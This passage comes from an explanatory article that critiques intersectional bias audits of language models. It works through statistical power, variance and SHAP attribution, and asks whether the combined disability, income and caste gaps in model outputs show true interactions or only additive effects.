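The strength of the evidence for those differences depends on the amount of data. Suppose each category had 500 explanations for disabled students and 500 for able-bodied ones, roughly what 100 profiles and 50 problems would supply. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of 2.2 grades, so each gap would have a standard error of 0.14 grades. A joint test of whether all four gaps are equal would then give a p-value of about 0.06, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that the gaps differ.

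The order of the disability gaps also doesn't fit a simple account of compounding disadvantage. The General category, the most privileged, has the second-largest gap, and the Scheduled Castes have the smallest.

#### Variance, attribution and elite colleges

Gupta and colleagues offer further evidence from an experiment that added attributes to the profiles in steps. The variance of the grade levels rose from 3.77 at the first step to 5.31 at the fourth, which they interpret as growing sensitivity to combined identities. But variance also grows when effects only add up. If the labels are independent of each other:

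total variance = variance from other sources + sum of the variances due to each attribute

An attribute with two equally common labels and a gap of g grades between them adds g²/4 to the variance, so a gap of 0.76 grades adds 0.14.

But ordinary gaps are too small to explain the whole rise. An increase of 1.54 would require a single gap of about 2.5 grades. Interactions might contribute, but so might anything else that makes the writing more varied, such as a longer and more specific profile, and we can't tell these causes apart from the total variance.

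The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each label. Disability made the largest contribution when the profiles included all the attributes, whereas income ranked first in the single-attribute tests. The researchers attribute this change to amplification. But SHAP divides any interaction effect among the labels involved, so a high score for disability doesn't show whether its effect depends on income or caste.

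One of their findings fits well with an additive model, in which each label has the same effect whatever the other labels are. Among IIT students alone, disability still lowered the explanations by 0.68 grades, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that prestige in one respect leaves disadvantage in another intact.

### How much data does an interaction need?

In the earlier example of 400 explanations, the interaction had twice the standard error of an average gap. The same ratio holds for any number of explanations, N, split equally among the four combinations of income and disability. If σ is the standard deviation within each group, the average disability gap compares two halves of the data:

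standard error of the average gap = σ × √[1/(N/2) + 1/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines the averages of four quarters, each with its own error:

standard error of the interaction = σ × √[4/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so finding an interaction as large as the average gap takes four times as much data as finding the gap itself. Finding an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as much.

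The table applies this to the American disability gap of 0.76 grades, with a standard deviation of 2. It shows how many independent explanations are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

| Effect | Size in grades | Explanations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average disability gap | 0.76 | about 220 |
| Interaction of the same size | 0.76 | about 870 |
| Interaction half as large | 0.38 | about 3,500 |
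| Interaction a quarter as large | 0.19 | about 13,900 |

These numbers are for a single planned test. An auditor who searched 738 combinations and used the Bonferroni correction would need about three times as many explanations.

The American part of the audit by Gupta and colleagues has 5,000 exam explanations per model. About two-thirds are for high- or low-income students, enough to detect an income–disability interaction of roughly 0.4 grades if the explanations were independent. But these explanations come from only about 67 student profiles, or 17 per combination of income and disability. Adding more exam problems would not correct a chance imbalance in the students' colleges or locations.

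The audit by Rahul and colleagues is larger but still misses small interactions. When they planted five interactions at random, their test found 95% of those of one standard deviation, 52% of those of 0.5 and 2% of those of 0.2. The American disability gap is 0.38 standard deviations, so the test would probably miss an interaction of that size more often than not. The 3.0% figure therefore includes only pairs with an interaction large enough for the test to find.

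### Other tests of combined bias

Several other methods detect changes that appear when labels combine, but don't check whether the separate effects explain them. HInter, described in the previous section, reports a hidden failure when two changes together alter a model's answer but neither does so alone. Rahul and colleagues applied this rule to their own data, and it flagged every pair of labels in every model, including a pair they had chosen because they expected little interaction. It also flagged nearly every question in artificial data with purely additive effects. They note that this doesn't make HInter less useful for finding prompts that produce bad answers.

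The ComFair benchmark has a similar limit. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added attributes to test questions that mention one, producing 479,066 new versions. In one question, a woman who is good at science wants to study mathematics, while a man wants to switch to film. A model correctly said that the woman wanted to study a scientific subject. When the researchers described both students as Asian, it said the man did.

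Changes like this were common and went in both directions. In a task of recognising biased text, Zhang and colleagues added the label "Black" to items about gender. GPT-5-mini then got 17% of its previously correct answers wrong and 52% of its previously wrong answers right. An audit that reported only the overall score would hide much of these changes.

The researchers also checked whether any extra word would have the same effect. In a different task, adding "Black" raised the average score of five models by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding "standing" lowered it by 0.01, so the demographic label did matter. But the comparison doesn't include the race label without the gender label, so it can't show whether race and gender interact or race just has its own effect.

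Fairness measures for ordinary prediction programs seem to have the same weakness. According to Rahul and colleagues, Kanubala and Valera (2025) showed in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* that common intersectional measures respond more to the sum of the biases tied to each attribute than to interactions between attributes.

### How far does the criticism go?

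Disadvantages do harm even when their effects only add up, but the remedy depends on whether they interact. A developer who removed the income gap and the disability gap separately would also remove the combined gap if the effects were additive, but part of it could remain if they interacted.

The criticism also applies more to Gupta and colleagues' wording than to the number of errors they made. They discuss a limited number of combinations and do not search hundreds of them for flags, so the figure of 66.1 false flags doesn't apply to their audit. Their evidence that combined gaps can be wide is sound, but their claim that these gaps exceed the sum of the separate effects needs more support.

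The 3.0% figure doesn't transfer directly to American students either. Rahul and colleagues used Indian profiles without a disability label, and their models rated personality and mood, which is a different task from writing an explanation for a student. All 13 open models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test covers only pairs of labels, so it could easily miss an effect that requires three.

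The share of interactions also depends on how an auditor measures the answers. The same test flagged 7.5% of the cells when applied to the 82 separate ratings instead of the nine summary scores. Effects may be additive on one scale but not on another, so neither figure is the true share.

A broad search can also miss an interaction that a targeted test would find. In the main search, no combination that included a caste label was significant in more than four of the 13 open models. But there were so many caste labels that each combination had few profiles, and 47 combinations of caste and socioeconomic status had too few to test.

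Rahul and colleagues wrote four versions of each profile that differed only in whether they changed the first label, the second, both or neither. They expected only a small interaction between two minor changes, one in age and one in class, and compared the other interactions with it.

| Labels changed | Typical size of the interaction | Open models in which it was clearly larger than the comparison |
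|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class (comparison) | 0.47 | – |

The interaction between caste and class was about as large as the strongest one from the main search. Models typically rated poor Dalits, who belong to the most oppressed castes, as more conscientious than the separate effects of the two labels would suggest. For anxiety and depression, the direction of the interaction varied between models.

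The same design would work for income and disability in tutoring. A model would explain each problem four times, once for each combination of high or low income and disability or no disability. Comparing explanations of the same problem removes much of the noise. If the grade levels of those explanations correlated at 0.8, about 175 problems would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.38 grades. That is fewer than the 207 topics in the original tutoring audit.
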